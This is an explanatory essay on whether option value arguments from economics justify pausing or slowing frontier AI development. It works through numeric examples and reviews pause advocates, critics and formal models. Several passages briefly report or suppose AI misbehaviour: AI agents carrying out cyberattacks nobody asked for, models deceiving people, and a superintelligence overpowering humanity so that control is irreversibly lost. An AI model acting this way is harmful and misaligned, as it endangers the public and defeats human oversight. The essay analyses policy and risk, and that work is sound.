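# Option value arguments for pausing or slowing frontier AI development

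## What option value means and when it favours waiting

Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Economists developed the idea to explain why it can be right to postpone a step that looks worth taking today. Clearing a forest for farmland or building a factory may look profitable on the best current estimates, but the owner can still do better by waiting a year if the step is hard to undo and they are likely to learn more in that time.

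A pause in AI development here means a halt to training more capable frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), either for a fixed term or until some condition holds. Since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months, advocates have often argued that advanced AI could do irreversible harm and that waiting would let people decide with better knowledge. Whether this is an option value argument depends on some fairly exact conditions, which economists worked out decades earlier for decisions about land and factories.

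### Two versions of the idea

The textbook rule for judging a project is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, discount future outcomes, add up the results, and go ahead if the total, called the expected net present value, is positive. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the rule can mislead when a project is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain.

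Fisher (1997) presents a simple version of their model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A landowner chooses in each of two periods whether to preserve a tract or develop it, and land developed in the first period must stay developed in the second. What the land will be worth in the second period under either use is unknown until that period begins. An analyst who replaces those later values with their current averages treats the owner as if she had to make both decisions at the start, and so undervalues preserving the land in the first period. Fisher concedes that he and generations of other cost–benefit analysts did this.

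Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value, the part of the value of waiting that comes only from new information arriving before an irreversible choice. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe it as a shadow tax on development that would lead a planner who ignores future information to choose as well as one who anticipates it. Claude Henry published a closely related result, the "irreversibility effect", in 1974. As Rauchs and Willinger (1996) put it in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, a rational agent who expects more information before later choices will take a less irreversible position today. They tested this prediction in an experiment, and the subjects' choices strongly supported it.

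A second version grew out of corporate finance. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) treats the chance to invest as something like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset later at a fixed price. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with even odds. At 10% interest, building today has a net present value of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net present value of $386. The flexibility to wait is worth the $86 difference. A firm that builds today gives up its option and should count that loss as a cost of building.

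Neither version of option value requires the decision-maker to dislike risk, which distinguishes both from general appeals to caution. In Pindyck's example, a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome still has reason to wait.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer could build an advanced AI system now, with an 80% chance that it is worth 100 and a 20% chance that it is worth −300. The numbers are invented and the units do not matter. Suppose also that anything gained one period later counts for 5% less (a discount factor of 0.95), and that after one period the developer will know which case is true.

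| Course of action | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 0.95 × 20 | 19 |
| Wait, learn the truth, build only if it is good | 0.95 × 0.8 × 100 | 76 |
| Never build | | 0 |

Building now has a positive expected value, so the textbook rule recommends it. Waiting without learning is worth slightly less, because the developer takes the same gamble later. Waiting and learning is worth almost four times as much as building now. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, 76 − 19 = 57. This equals the discounted expected loss that the developer avoids, 0.95 × 0.2 × 300. Information has value here only because it would change the developer's decision in one of the two cases.

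Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 56, the difference between the best the developer can do when waiting is possible (76) and the best she can do if the choice is now or never (20). Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the general relation between this measure and quasi-option value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, whereas the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain from waiting, given that one will learn. Fisher had argued that the two were the same, but Traeger credits Mensink and Requate (2005) with showing that they are not. The terms are still used inconsistently; the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, uses that term for a formula that would give 56 in this example.

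A gap of one unit between the two values hardly matters, but it widens as delay destroys more of the project's value. Suppose the discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.2, so that a period's delay destroys four-fifths of that value. Waiting and learning is now worth 16 and waiting without learning is worth 4, so the quasi-option value is 12. But building at once is worth 20, so the developer should not wait, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero. An advocate of delay therefore needs to show more than that waiting would teach us something valuable. The postponed project, including the value of what we learn, has to be worth more than the project today. Arrow and Fisher recognised this in their original account, in which irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting and the reduced benefit is then weighed in the usual way.

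An analysis that compares building now with waiting, learning and then choosing well already includes option value, so adding it at the end would count it twice. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critic A. Myrick Freeman that option value is a product of a properly structured decision analysis and cannot be estimated separately.

### Four conditions

The 76 in the table rests on four assumptions, and the argument for waiting weakens as any of them gives way.

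The step has to be irreversible, in the sense that nobody can undo it without prohibitive losses. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time is linear. For most purposes it is better to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, as the online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* recommends. The degree depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could reverse them if they tried. Suppose the developer could switch a bad system off as soon as the bad news came in, having lost 10 by then instead of 300. Building now would be worth 80 − 2 = 78, a little more than waiting. With these numbers, building now is better whenever the loss from a recoverable mistake is below 20.

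Waiting helps only if useful information arrives in time. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. In the example, even a one-in-ten chance that the period of waiting reveals the truth makes waiting worth 24.7, which still beats building. If delay halves the project's value, the chance of learning the truth has to exceed one in three for waiting to be better. It must also be possible to get the information without taking the step. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish facts that people can discover while the land stays untouched, such as the medicinal uses of its plants, from facts that only development reveals, such as whether there is oil under the sea bed. They accept that where learning happens only by building, the usual conclusion fails and the case for some development gets stronger.

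The case for waiting also depends on the choice staying open in the meantime. Pindyck mentions that it may not when a firm must invest quickly to pre-empt a competitor, or when a patent or mineral lease is about to expire. In the AI example, suppose there is an even chance that somebody else builds the same system during the wait. In half the cases the developer then faces the original gamble one period late, so waiting is worth 47.5 instead of 76. That is still more than the 20 from building now, but the calculation assumes that the rival's system is no more dangerous than the developer's own. The developer must also be able to act on what she learns, because the information is worth nothing to her if she has to build regardless.

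Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) argues that one should invest only when deferring would lose more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. With full learning, the developer should wait as long as a period's delay destroys less than three-quarters of the project's value. That leaves a generous margin for waiting, as do other results in the investment literature. In the simulations of *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), reasonable-looking assumptions can make it best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs. Evidence from environmental policy is thinner and less striking. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

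Option value favours whichever course leaves more choices open, which is not always waiting, because delay can also do irreversible damage. For example, global warming continues while action is postponed, and much of it is irreversible. This counts against the argument, made by some people, for waiting until the science improves because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered.

The theory is best established for all-or-nothing choices. It is less settled for choices of degree, such as how much to slow AI development. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) review earlier work suggesting that the prospect of learning often does not favour the more flexible choice when people can choose how much to invest and benefits do not rise in proportion to the investment. They conclude that this irreversibility effect does hold widely,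 with two exceptions that they consider special and probably unimportant in practice.

### Three arguments that end in "wait"

*Adding important nuances* describes two ways in which acting later could be better than acting now: we may be better informed by then, or the action may have become more beneficial. Only the first is option value, so someone can favour delay without relying on option value. An argument for delay is an option value argument when it rests on people learning something in the meantime that could change their decision about whether to build.

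Buying time is a different argument for delay. It relies on the delay lowering the risk, through safety research or new institutions, so it would hold even if everyone already knew how large the risk is today. Suppose that a period of safety research cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%, but nobody learns which case is the real one. The developer still builds, one period late, and the expected value is 0.95 × (85 − 45) = 38, compared with 20 for building now.

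Arguments from option value and arguments for buying time often appear together, because one research programme may produce both a test that detects a dangerous system and a technique that makes it less dangerous. They differ in what would end the delay. If the delay would end when a question is answered, and the answer could be that the system was safe all along, the argument is about option value. If it would end when something has been built, such as a reliable method of control or a working regulator, the argument is about buying time.

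A text makes a plain expected value argument when the predicted harm, weighted by its stated probability, already outweighs the benefits of going ahead. If the chance of disaster in the example rises to 30%, building now is worth 70 − 90 = −20. The developer should refuse, even if waiting would teach her nothing or were impossible. Traeger makes the same point with a variant of his example in which a lower payoff makes the project's expected value negative.

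This classification depends heavily on the size of the feared loss. With a loss of 300, the odds of disaster must pass 25% before plain expected value rules out building, but with a loss of 9,900 the threshold falls to 1%. Writers concerned with human extinction will therefore often have a complete case against building without appealing to learning. Option value still gives them a reason to prefer a pause to a permanent ban. At a 30% chance of losing 300, for example, waiting and learning is worth 0.95 × 0.7 × 100 = 66.5, while never building is worth nothing.

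## What pause advocates argue, and how much of it is option value

The best-known public arguments for pausing AI hardly mention option value, and most do not depend on it. Their proponents mostly want time to make AI safer, or believe the odds are already so bad that nobody should go ahead. Many also want developers to prove a system safe before they build it, which puts the burden of proof on developers but makes no claim about the value of waiting.

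### Proof before building

The demand for proof is central to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, released the same month by OpenAI, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It argued that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and that they should be more confident when the possible effects are larger. Labs and outside experts would spend the pause writing safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

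That last phrase comes from criminal law, where the prosecution carries the burden of proof, but here the developer carries it. Such a rule often, but not always, gives the same advice as option value. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has an 80% chance of a good result, and a regulator demands 95%. If waiting will reveal the truth, the regulator and the economist agree that she should wait. If waiting will reveal nothing, the economist tells her to build at once, because building now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 19, while the regulator still forbids it. One reason to side with the regulator is the institute's own, that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions for everyone else. But that is an argument about authority, and it would hold even if nobody expected to learn anything by waiting.

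Becoming confident is a kind of learning, so the letter leaves some room for option value. But most of the work the institute proposed involves building things: protocols, auditors, regulators with new powers, liability rules, and a way to track large pools of computing power. These would make AI less dangerous or help society cope with it, but they would not show how dangerous it had been in the first place. The letter is therefore mainly a burden-of-proof rule combined with an argument for gaining time, and it never uses the terms "option value" or "irreversible".

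In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the date on the letter, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the work would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months and hoped that a pause would help create the political will for it. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The short duration therefore limited the downside of pausing, but it had no connection to when anyone would know more, which is where someone arguing from option value would have started.

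The institute came closest to an option value argument when it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) because of possible hazards. At the conference, leading researchers and government experts prohibited some experiments and designed rules under which others could go ahead. They made these decisions after reassessing the hazards, much as the landowner decides what to do once she knows what her land is worth. Yet the institute credited biotechnology's later progress to the safety rules and to the trust that reassessment created between scientists and the public. Because safety rules lower a risk, even Asilomar is largely a case of buying time.

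In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement that dropped the fixed term. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, covered the statement in its newsletter. According to the newsletter, Dean Ball, a policy writer, and others objected that the statement lacked detail on how a moratorium would work.

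The words "will be done safely" most naturally mean that somebody has to work out a safe method before the ban can end. Ending a ban when scientists agree still sounds more like option value than ending it after six months does, because a consensus can form in either direction, and scientists might discover that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Public support is a different kind of requirement because its purpose is consent. A developer who knew for certain that her system was worth 100 would still have to wait for public support.

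PauseAI, a network of volunteers and local groups that campaigns for an international treaty, would keep the burden of proof in place even if nobody ever meets it. In its *FAQ*, the group calls for a ban on more powerful general systems until people know how to build "provably safe" AI and have it under democratic control. The proposal from PauseAI (2024) would allow training beyond GPT-4 only where developers can guarantee safety. Under that proposal, if nobody ever solves alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, then nobody should ever train such systems.

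Option value does not support that last step. A developer who has learned all she ever will must choose between building, worth 20 in the example, and never building, worth nothing. Never building makes sense only if the gamble is much worse than the one in the example or if she has no right to take it on other people's behalf, and PauseAI argues both.

### When the odds already decide the matter

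In its best-known image, PauseAI asks whether you would board an aeroplane whose engineers think it has a 14% chance of crashing. The 14% is the average probability that AI researchers gave for a very bad outcome. Their median answer was 5%, and the average among AI safety specialists was 30%. PauseAI notes that selection bias could push the estimates up or down.

This is a plain expected value argument. With the stakes of the earlier example, a 14% chance of disaster would leave building worth 86 − 42 = 44, so the developer should go ahead. She should refuse only if the loss exceeds about 614, or six times the gain. At the median estimate of 5%, the threshold is 1,900, or nineteen times the gain. Most people value their lives at far more than nineteen times the pleasure of a flight, so the image is persuasive at either probability, and it is fair to think that the loss from human extinction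 would also exceed nineteen times the gain from building.

PauseAI's aircraft analogy doesn't involve learning. A passenger who cared about option value would ask to wait for an inspection and board if the aircraft proved sound, but PauseAI asks only whether to get on. It also describes the trip as a test flight, which is awkward because flying an aircraft is one way engineers find out whether a design works.

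Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years, thinks the odds are far worse. He declined to sign the 2023 letter because it asked for too little. In "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", published in TIME that March, he wrote that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved.

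One part of his case resembles the economists' idea of irreversibility. Engineers usually learn from failure, but he argued that people who get superintelligence wrong on the first critical try "do not get to learn" because they are dead. His May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) explains this argument, using the Viking 1 Mars lander as one example. NASA's engineers had built the lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update that accidentally overwrote the antenna-pointing software. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

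Yudkowsky argues that researchers can learn only from experiments they survive, so they have to experiment on AI systems too weak to kill everyone. In his view, somebody will eventually build a system that is strong enough. It will differ from the weaker ones in many ways, including that it can correctly judge that it would win against humanity. Methods that worked on the weaker systems will then have to work on this one the first time. Yudkowsky accepts that experiments on weaker systems are useful but denies that they will teach people enough. His critics dispute how much of what researchers learn from them will carry over.

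This is an extreme form of irreversibility. A landowner who clears her forest too early at least survives to make the next decision. But at Yudkowsky's odds, the value of learning is small compared with the harm avoided by not building. He gave no exact figure in the article, so suppose the chance of a good outcome is 5% and the rest of the earlier example is unchanged.

| Course of action | 80% chance of a good outcome | 5% chance of a good outcome |
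|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 | −280 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 19 | −266 |
| Wait, learn the truth, build only if it is good | 76 | 4.75 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

Refusing to build is 280 better than building, and the chance of good news adds only 4.75 to that. A worse catastrophe would strengthen the already decisive case against building now, but it would not change the 4.75, because a developer who learns the truth in time never suffers the loss. Yudkowsky's argument would need option value only if a good outcome were more than nineteen times as good as the catastrophe is bad, since building with a 5% chance of a good outcome would then have a positive expected value.

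He wants to use the delay to improve the odds of success. He wrote that surviving superintelligence is possible in principle but would take "precision and preparation and new scientific insights", and that solving the safety problem could easily take thirty years or more. In the example, research would have to raise the chance of success from 5% to above 75% before building was worth doing. His case combines an argument for buying time with an expected value argument for stopping.

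Yudkowsky repeated the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute has since drafted an international agreement for such a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. They want nations to enforce a ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's summary of the book in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

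### Time for safety work to catch up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is far more optimistic, and he wants to slow AI development without stopping it. Under his plan, Anthropic would go on training models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed holding back the growth of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He was persuaded because AI was speeding up the research that produces the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. He argued for gaining time because he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

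Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, are an almost endless source of insight. His objection applies to a pause for option value as much as to one that buys time, because the value of either depends on what people can learn from research on the systems they already have.

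In November, Amodei (2026) came close to rejecting the option value framework in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He criticised people who picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. In the worked example, by contrast, the system is good or bad from the start and the developer waits to find out which. Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is structured like an option, because the decision depends on what the company learns.

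Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible "in order to buy time" and signal seriousness to China, and then to negotiate an international deal. If China proved determined to race, the group thinks development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. This plan also involves learning, but about whether China will cooperate.

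*Pausing AI is positive expected value*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the value of buying time by comparing superintelligence by 2034 with superintelligence delayed to 2100. It puts the chance of a good outcome at 50% in 2034 and 70% in 2100, assuming the extra decades allow more safety research. It values a good outcome at 10²⁶ dollars and a bad one at −10¹⁸ dollars, based on a trillion future lives at a million dollars each. The delay itself costs 10²⁴ dollars in lives lost and suffering prolonged. On these figures, the expected value is about 5 × 10²⁵ dollars for building by 2034 and about 7 × 10²⁵ dollars for waiting until 2100.

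This calculation assumes that somebody builds superintelligence in both cases, with no chance to learn beforehand that it would go badly and decide against it. Adding that chance would make almost no difference. Perfect knowledge in 2100 would avoid an expected loss of 30% of 10¹⁸, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, because the essay values a good outcome at a hundred million times the loss from a bad one. With those values, even Yudkowsky's odds would not rule out building superintelligence, since a 5% chance of 10²⁶ far outweighs the loss.

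The case for waiting therefore depends on how much it improves the odds. The delay gives up 1% of the prize, so an improvement of more than about half a percentage point would justify it. The 20 points are an assumption, and the essay suggests that anyone who agrees that time helps safety research add at least that much. One commenter objected that civilisation might permanently collapse in the meantime without advanced AI. With the essay's other numbers, waiting is still better unless the chance of such a collapse before 2100 exceeds about 28%.

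### The Industrial Revolution objection

The term "option value" appears in a February 2024 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. In the thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Matthew Barnett asked why so few effective altruists had explored the case for speeding up AI. Emre Kaplan replied that delay had "option value" and would bring information. He wrote that the changes AI brings are very likely to be irreversible and that people are still learning about AI as they study it, so taking more time to think before training the most powerful systems makes the world less likely to get locked into a poor outcome. In his view, raising the chance of "utopia" over "mediocrity" by 2% matters far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner.

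Kaplan covered the conditions on irreversibility, information and the losses from delay, omitting only whether the choice would stay open in the meantime. But his comparison favors delay only for someone very patient. Suppose the chance of utopia is 50% today and mediocrity is worth nothing. Adding two percentage points to that chance raises the expected value by 4%, so a ten-year delay that achieves this is worthwhile only if it destroys less than about 4% of utopia's value, or 0.4% a year. If each year of delay destroyed 5% of the remaining value, as each period does in the worked example, ten years would destroy about 40%. Kaplan is right if most of the value lies in a very long future, where ten years hardly count.

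Barnett replied, without disputing the arithmetic, that all actions are irreversible in a sense and that large changes tend to be less reversible than small ones, so Kaplan's argument seemed to reduce to a general rule of delaying large changes. Following that rule in the past, he argued, would have delayed the Industrial Revolution and all sorts of social and moral progress, "which seems wrong".

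The reply is effective against the rule Barnett stated, but that rule leaves out two of the economists' conditions, timely information and tolerable harm from delay. The Industrial Revolution met both poorly. People learned what factories, railways and coal smoke would do to them largely by living with them, and no authority could have halted the whole process, studied it and then chosen. Delay would also have kept a great many people poor for longer. Much of the change came in small steps, such as a single mill or railway line, that people could abandon or regulate if they went badly.

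Industrialisation was not fully reversible. Carbon dioxide from burning coal has altered the climate for centuries to come, and better information might have led people to industrialise differently. Another commenter, Michael_PJ, doubted that people at the time could have used whatever they learned from a delay. He thought that delaying might have been right if they could have, and that things going well overall does not show that caution would have been the wrong attitude beforehand.

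Barnett's comparison is still a problem for anyone who relies on option value. In the worked example, where a period of delay loses only 5%, even a 2% chance of learning the truth is enough to make waiting better. With a threshold that low, an advocate who assumes that delay loses almost nothing can justify postponing almost any large and uncertain change. The advocate therefore has to show that AI differs from the steam engine in what people could learn before going ahead. Kaplan's evidence was that researchers are still learning about AI as they study it, but much of what they were learning in 2024 came from models that companies had only just built.

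## What can be learned by waiting and what only by building

A pause has option value only if people can learn something useful by waiting, while AI capabilities stay fixed. Learning by building requires training or using more capable systems, so a pause stops it.

In the worked example, one period of waiting reveals for certain whether the system is good or bad. Suppose instead that the developer waits for a test that is right 70% of the time, for good and bad systems alike, and builds only if the system passes. The chance that the system is good and passes is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and the chance that it is bad and passes is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × (56 − 18), or about 36. That is less than half its value with a perfect test, but still well above the 20 from building now. Waiting is better than building now only if the test's accuracy is above about 58%, slightly more than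 the 50% expected from a coin toss.

A test that is right only 70% of the time is good enough here only because the loss is just three times the gain. With a loss of 9,900 and the same 20% chance of disaster, the developer would refuse to build today, and she would change her mind after a pass only if the test were right more than 96% of the time. The 70% test would be worth nothing, because she would refuse whatever the result. People who fear extinction therefore need very strong evidence from a pause before they can decide to build.

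### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists who have modelled learning about AI reach different conclusions, largely because they assume that the information comes from different sources. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, cite the Future of Life Institute's letter and ask whether slowing a promising technology could ever make sense. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Society learns just by watching, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

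The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest and speeding up once people are fairly sure that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a future one falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage, and because delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

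Acemoglu and Lensman's model offers a better argument for slow deployment than for a pause in training. In the model, the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, and a disaster would become apparent just as soon if no sector had adopted it. A year without a disaster is reassuring because one could have happened. If nobody trains a more capable system, such a year is little evidence that the system would be safe. Acemoglu and Lensman describe their assumption about learning as mostly a simplification, and they accept that early adoption may help people learn.

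Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite. In his two-period model, people can discover harm in the first period only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He contrasts this with "lab learning", his term for the kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

The proportions of the worked example show the difference most clearly. Suppose full adoption brings a gain of 1 in each period if AI is harmless and a loss of 3 if it is harmful, with a 20% chance of harm and a 5% discount on the second period. Gans's model then gives these values for how much AI to adopt in the first period.

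| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | Full adoption | Full adoption |
| From use | Full adoption | About two-thirds |
| In the laboratory | Full adoption | None, if the laboratory would detect a real harm more than 35% of the time |

When adoption is irreversible, the same stakes can justify either delaying all of it or doing most of it at once, depending only on where the information comes from. When adoption is reversible, learning from use favours faster adoption. Trying the technology can be worthwhile even with an expected loss in the first period, because people can stop if it proves harmful. With these numbers, it is worth trying at up to a 39% chance of harm, compared with 25% if people could learn nothing.

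Gans notes that laboratory testing works well for products such as drugs but can miss harms that depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. He focuses mainly on harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which leave people able to react. Learning from use does not help with a catastrophe that comes without warning, because people would discover it too late to stop it.

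### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that scales up a technology over time and cannot scale it back down. Information arrives both as the technology grows and as time passes. The firm is less cautious than society, either because other people bear some of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator does not know exactly how the firm learns or how reckless it is, so it looks for the policy whose worst-case outcome is best.

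That policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale the technology by each date but leaves it free to do as it likes below the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises the cap as evidence comes in.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy offers a better guarantee than the speed limit. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator cannot do better than follow its own preferred path. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Any reason strong enough to make a reckless firm cautious should also persuade society, so the firm's extra knowledge does no harm. When there are finitely many technology levels, the speed limit is also the only policy that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

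Koh and Sanguanmoo say that restraint today provides "the option value of halting tomorrow" if people learn in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous. A pause is the special case in which the cap stays flat for a while. A pause makes sense when useful information will arrive just by waiting and the next increase would be risky. If people can learn only from the next increase, a flat cap delays the benefits and they learn nothing, so a small increase may be better. The theorems do not establish which case describes AI today, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

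Buying time is a separate reason to go slowly, which the main model leaves out to isolate the value of learning. It is easy to add by assuming that a dangerous technology becomes safe at some rate, which may be lower once the technology has scaled further. In this version, waiting both reveals the risk and reduces it, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy.

Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 letter "seems premature" in hindsight. Their reasons are that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that continued scaling has taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers.

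The absence of harm is weak evidence that the letter was wrong when it was written. In the worked example, a system that turns out well is worth 100 to a developer who built it at once and 95 to one who waited. Waiting will therefore look like a mistake four times out of five, even though it was the better choice beforehand. We also learn little from a good outcome about whose odds were right. People who put the chance of disaster at 2% and people who put it at 20% both expected a good outcome, which is only about 1.2 times as likely on the first estimate. Many of the people most worried in 2023 were also thinking of systems much more capable than those built since.

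The point about scaling is stronger, because it concerns what researchers could have learned during a pause. If they learned things from later models that they could not have learned from GPT-4, a pause in 2023 would have produced less information than its supporters hoped. Some people made that argument at the time. But a six-month pause would only have postponed those lessons by about six months. The letter also relied mainly on the burden of proof and on gaining time for safety work, so the objection matters less to it than Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest when they call learning a key rationale for it.

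### The danger that continues during a pause

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of operating the current system from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause stops only the second, because existing systems stay in use. Meanwhile, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. If development then resumes on the path it would have taken anyway, a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only when it reduces later danger by more than the danger of operating existing systems during the pause.

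A short pause reduces total hazard if *mA* > *w*, where *m* is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard during the pause. A total hazard of *A* corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*A*).

Gan applies this to a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. In it, AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. At the start, *m* is about 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about fifty times as much hazard as it adds. A pause starts to add more hazard than it removes just before month 16, when the current system is already very dangerous and little hazard remains ahead. If safety research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and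 a pause only adds hazard.

The result depends heavily on *m*, which nobody has measured. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and he treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. His scenario therefore shows what would follow if safety research were that productive, but it doesn't provide evidence that safety research is that productive.

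A later pause can be better than an earlier one for two reasons. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from them has less time to become outdated before the most dangerous systems arrive. But a later pause does nothing to reduce the risk people face before it starts, and during the pause they live with a more dangerous system. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which developers move computing power from capability research to safety research. If research productivity stays constant and knowledge stays useful, pausing immediately is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

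If productivity triples over the 18 months and half of what researchers learn at the start becomes useless by the end, the best time to pause is after about nine months. Pausing then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. In this scenario, pausing at all matters much more than choosing the best time to do it, because most of the benefit comes from the extra time.

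### Research on weaker models

Gan's two reasons for pausing later resemble an objection that Nora Belrose (2023) made in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argued that a pause would lower the quality of alignment research by confining researchers to models like GPT-4 or weaker. In her view, alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, so alignment research may not do well while capabilities research is paused.

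A commenter in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* called the need for larger models "suspect" and pointed out that such a need would make any slowdown bad, however well governments carried it out. This is a real difficulty for Belrose because researchers could always learn something from the next model. Her argument therefore gives no reason to stop at any level of capability, including the last one before a system that people cannot control. Deciding when to pause requires comparing what researchers would learn from the next model with the danger of building it.

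The objection is also weaker now than it was in 2023. During a pause today, researchers could study models far more capable than GPT-4 and, as Amodei argues, there is much more to learn from them. Belrose's point was a good reason not to expect much from a pause in 2023, but it is a better argument for pausing later than for never pausing.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that stronger models would settle the matter. In a 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he predicted a "phase shift" when AI systems surpass the people supervising them. Until then, people can usually judge a model's work and correct its mistakes. After the shift, models will increasingly determine the feedback used to train their successors. All the evidence so far comes from before it.

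As an example of good behaviour failing to carry over, he described Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind. It had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

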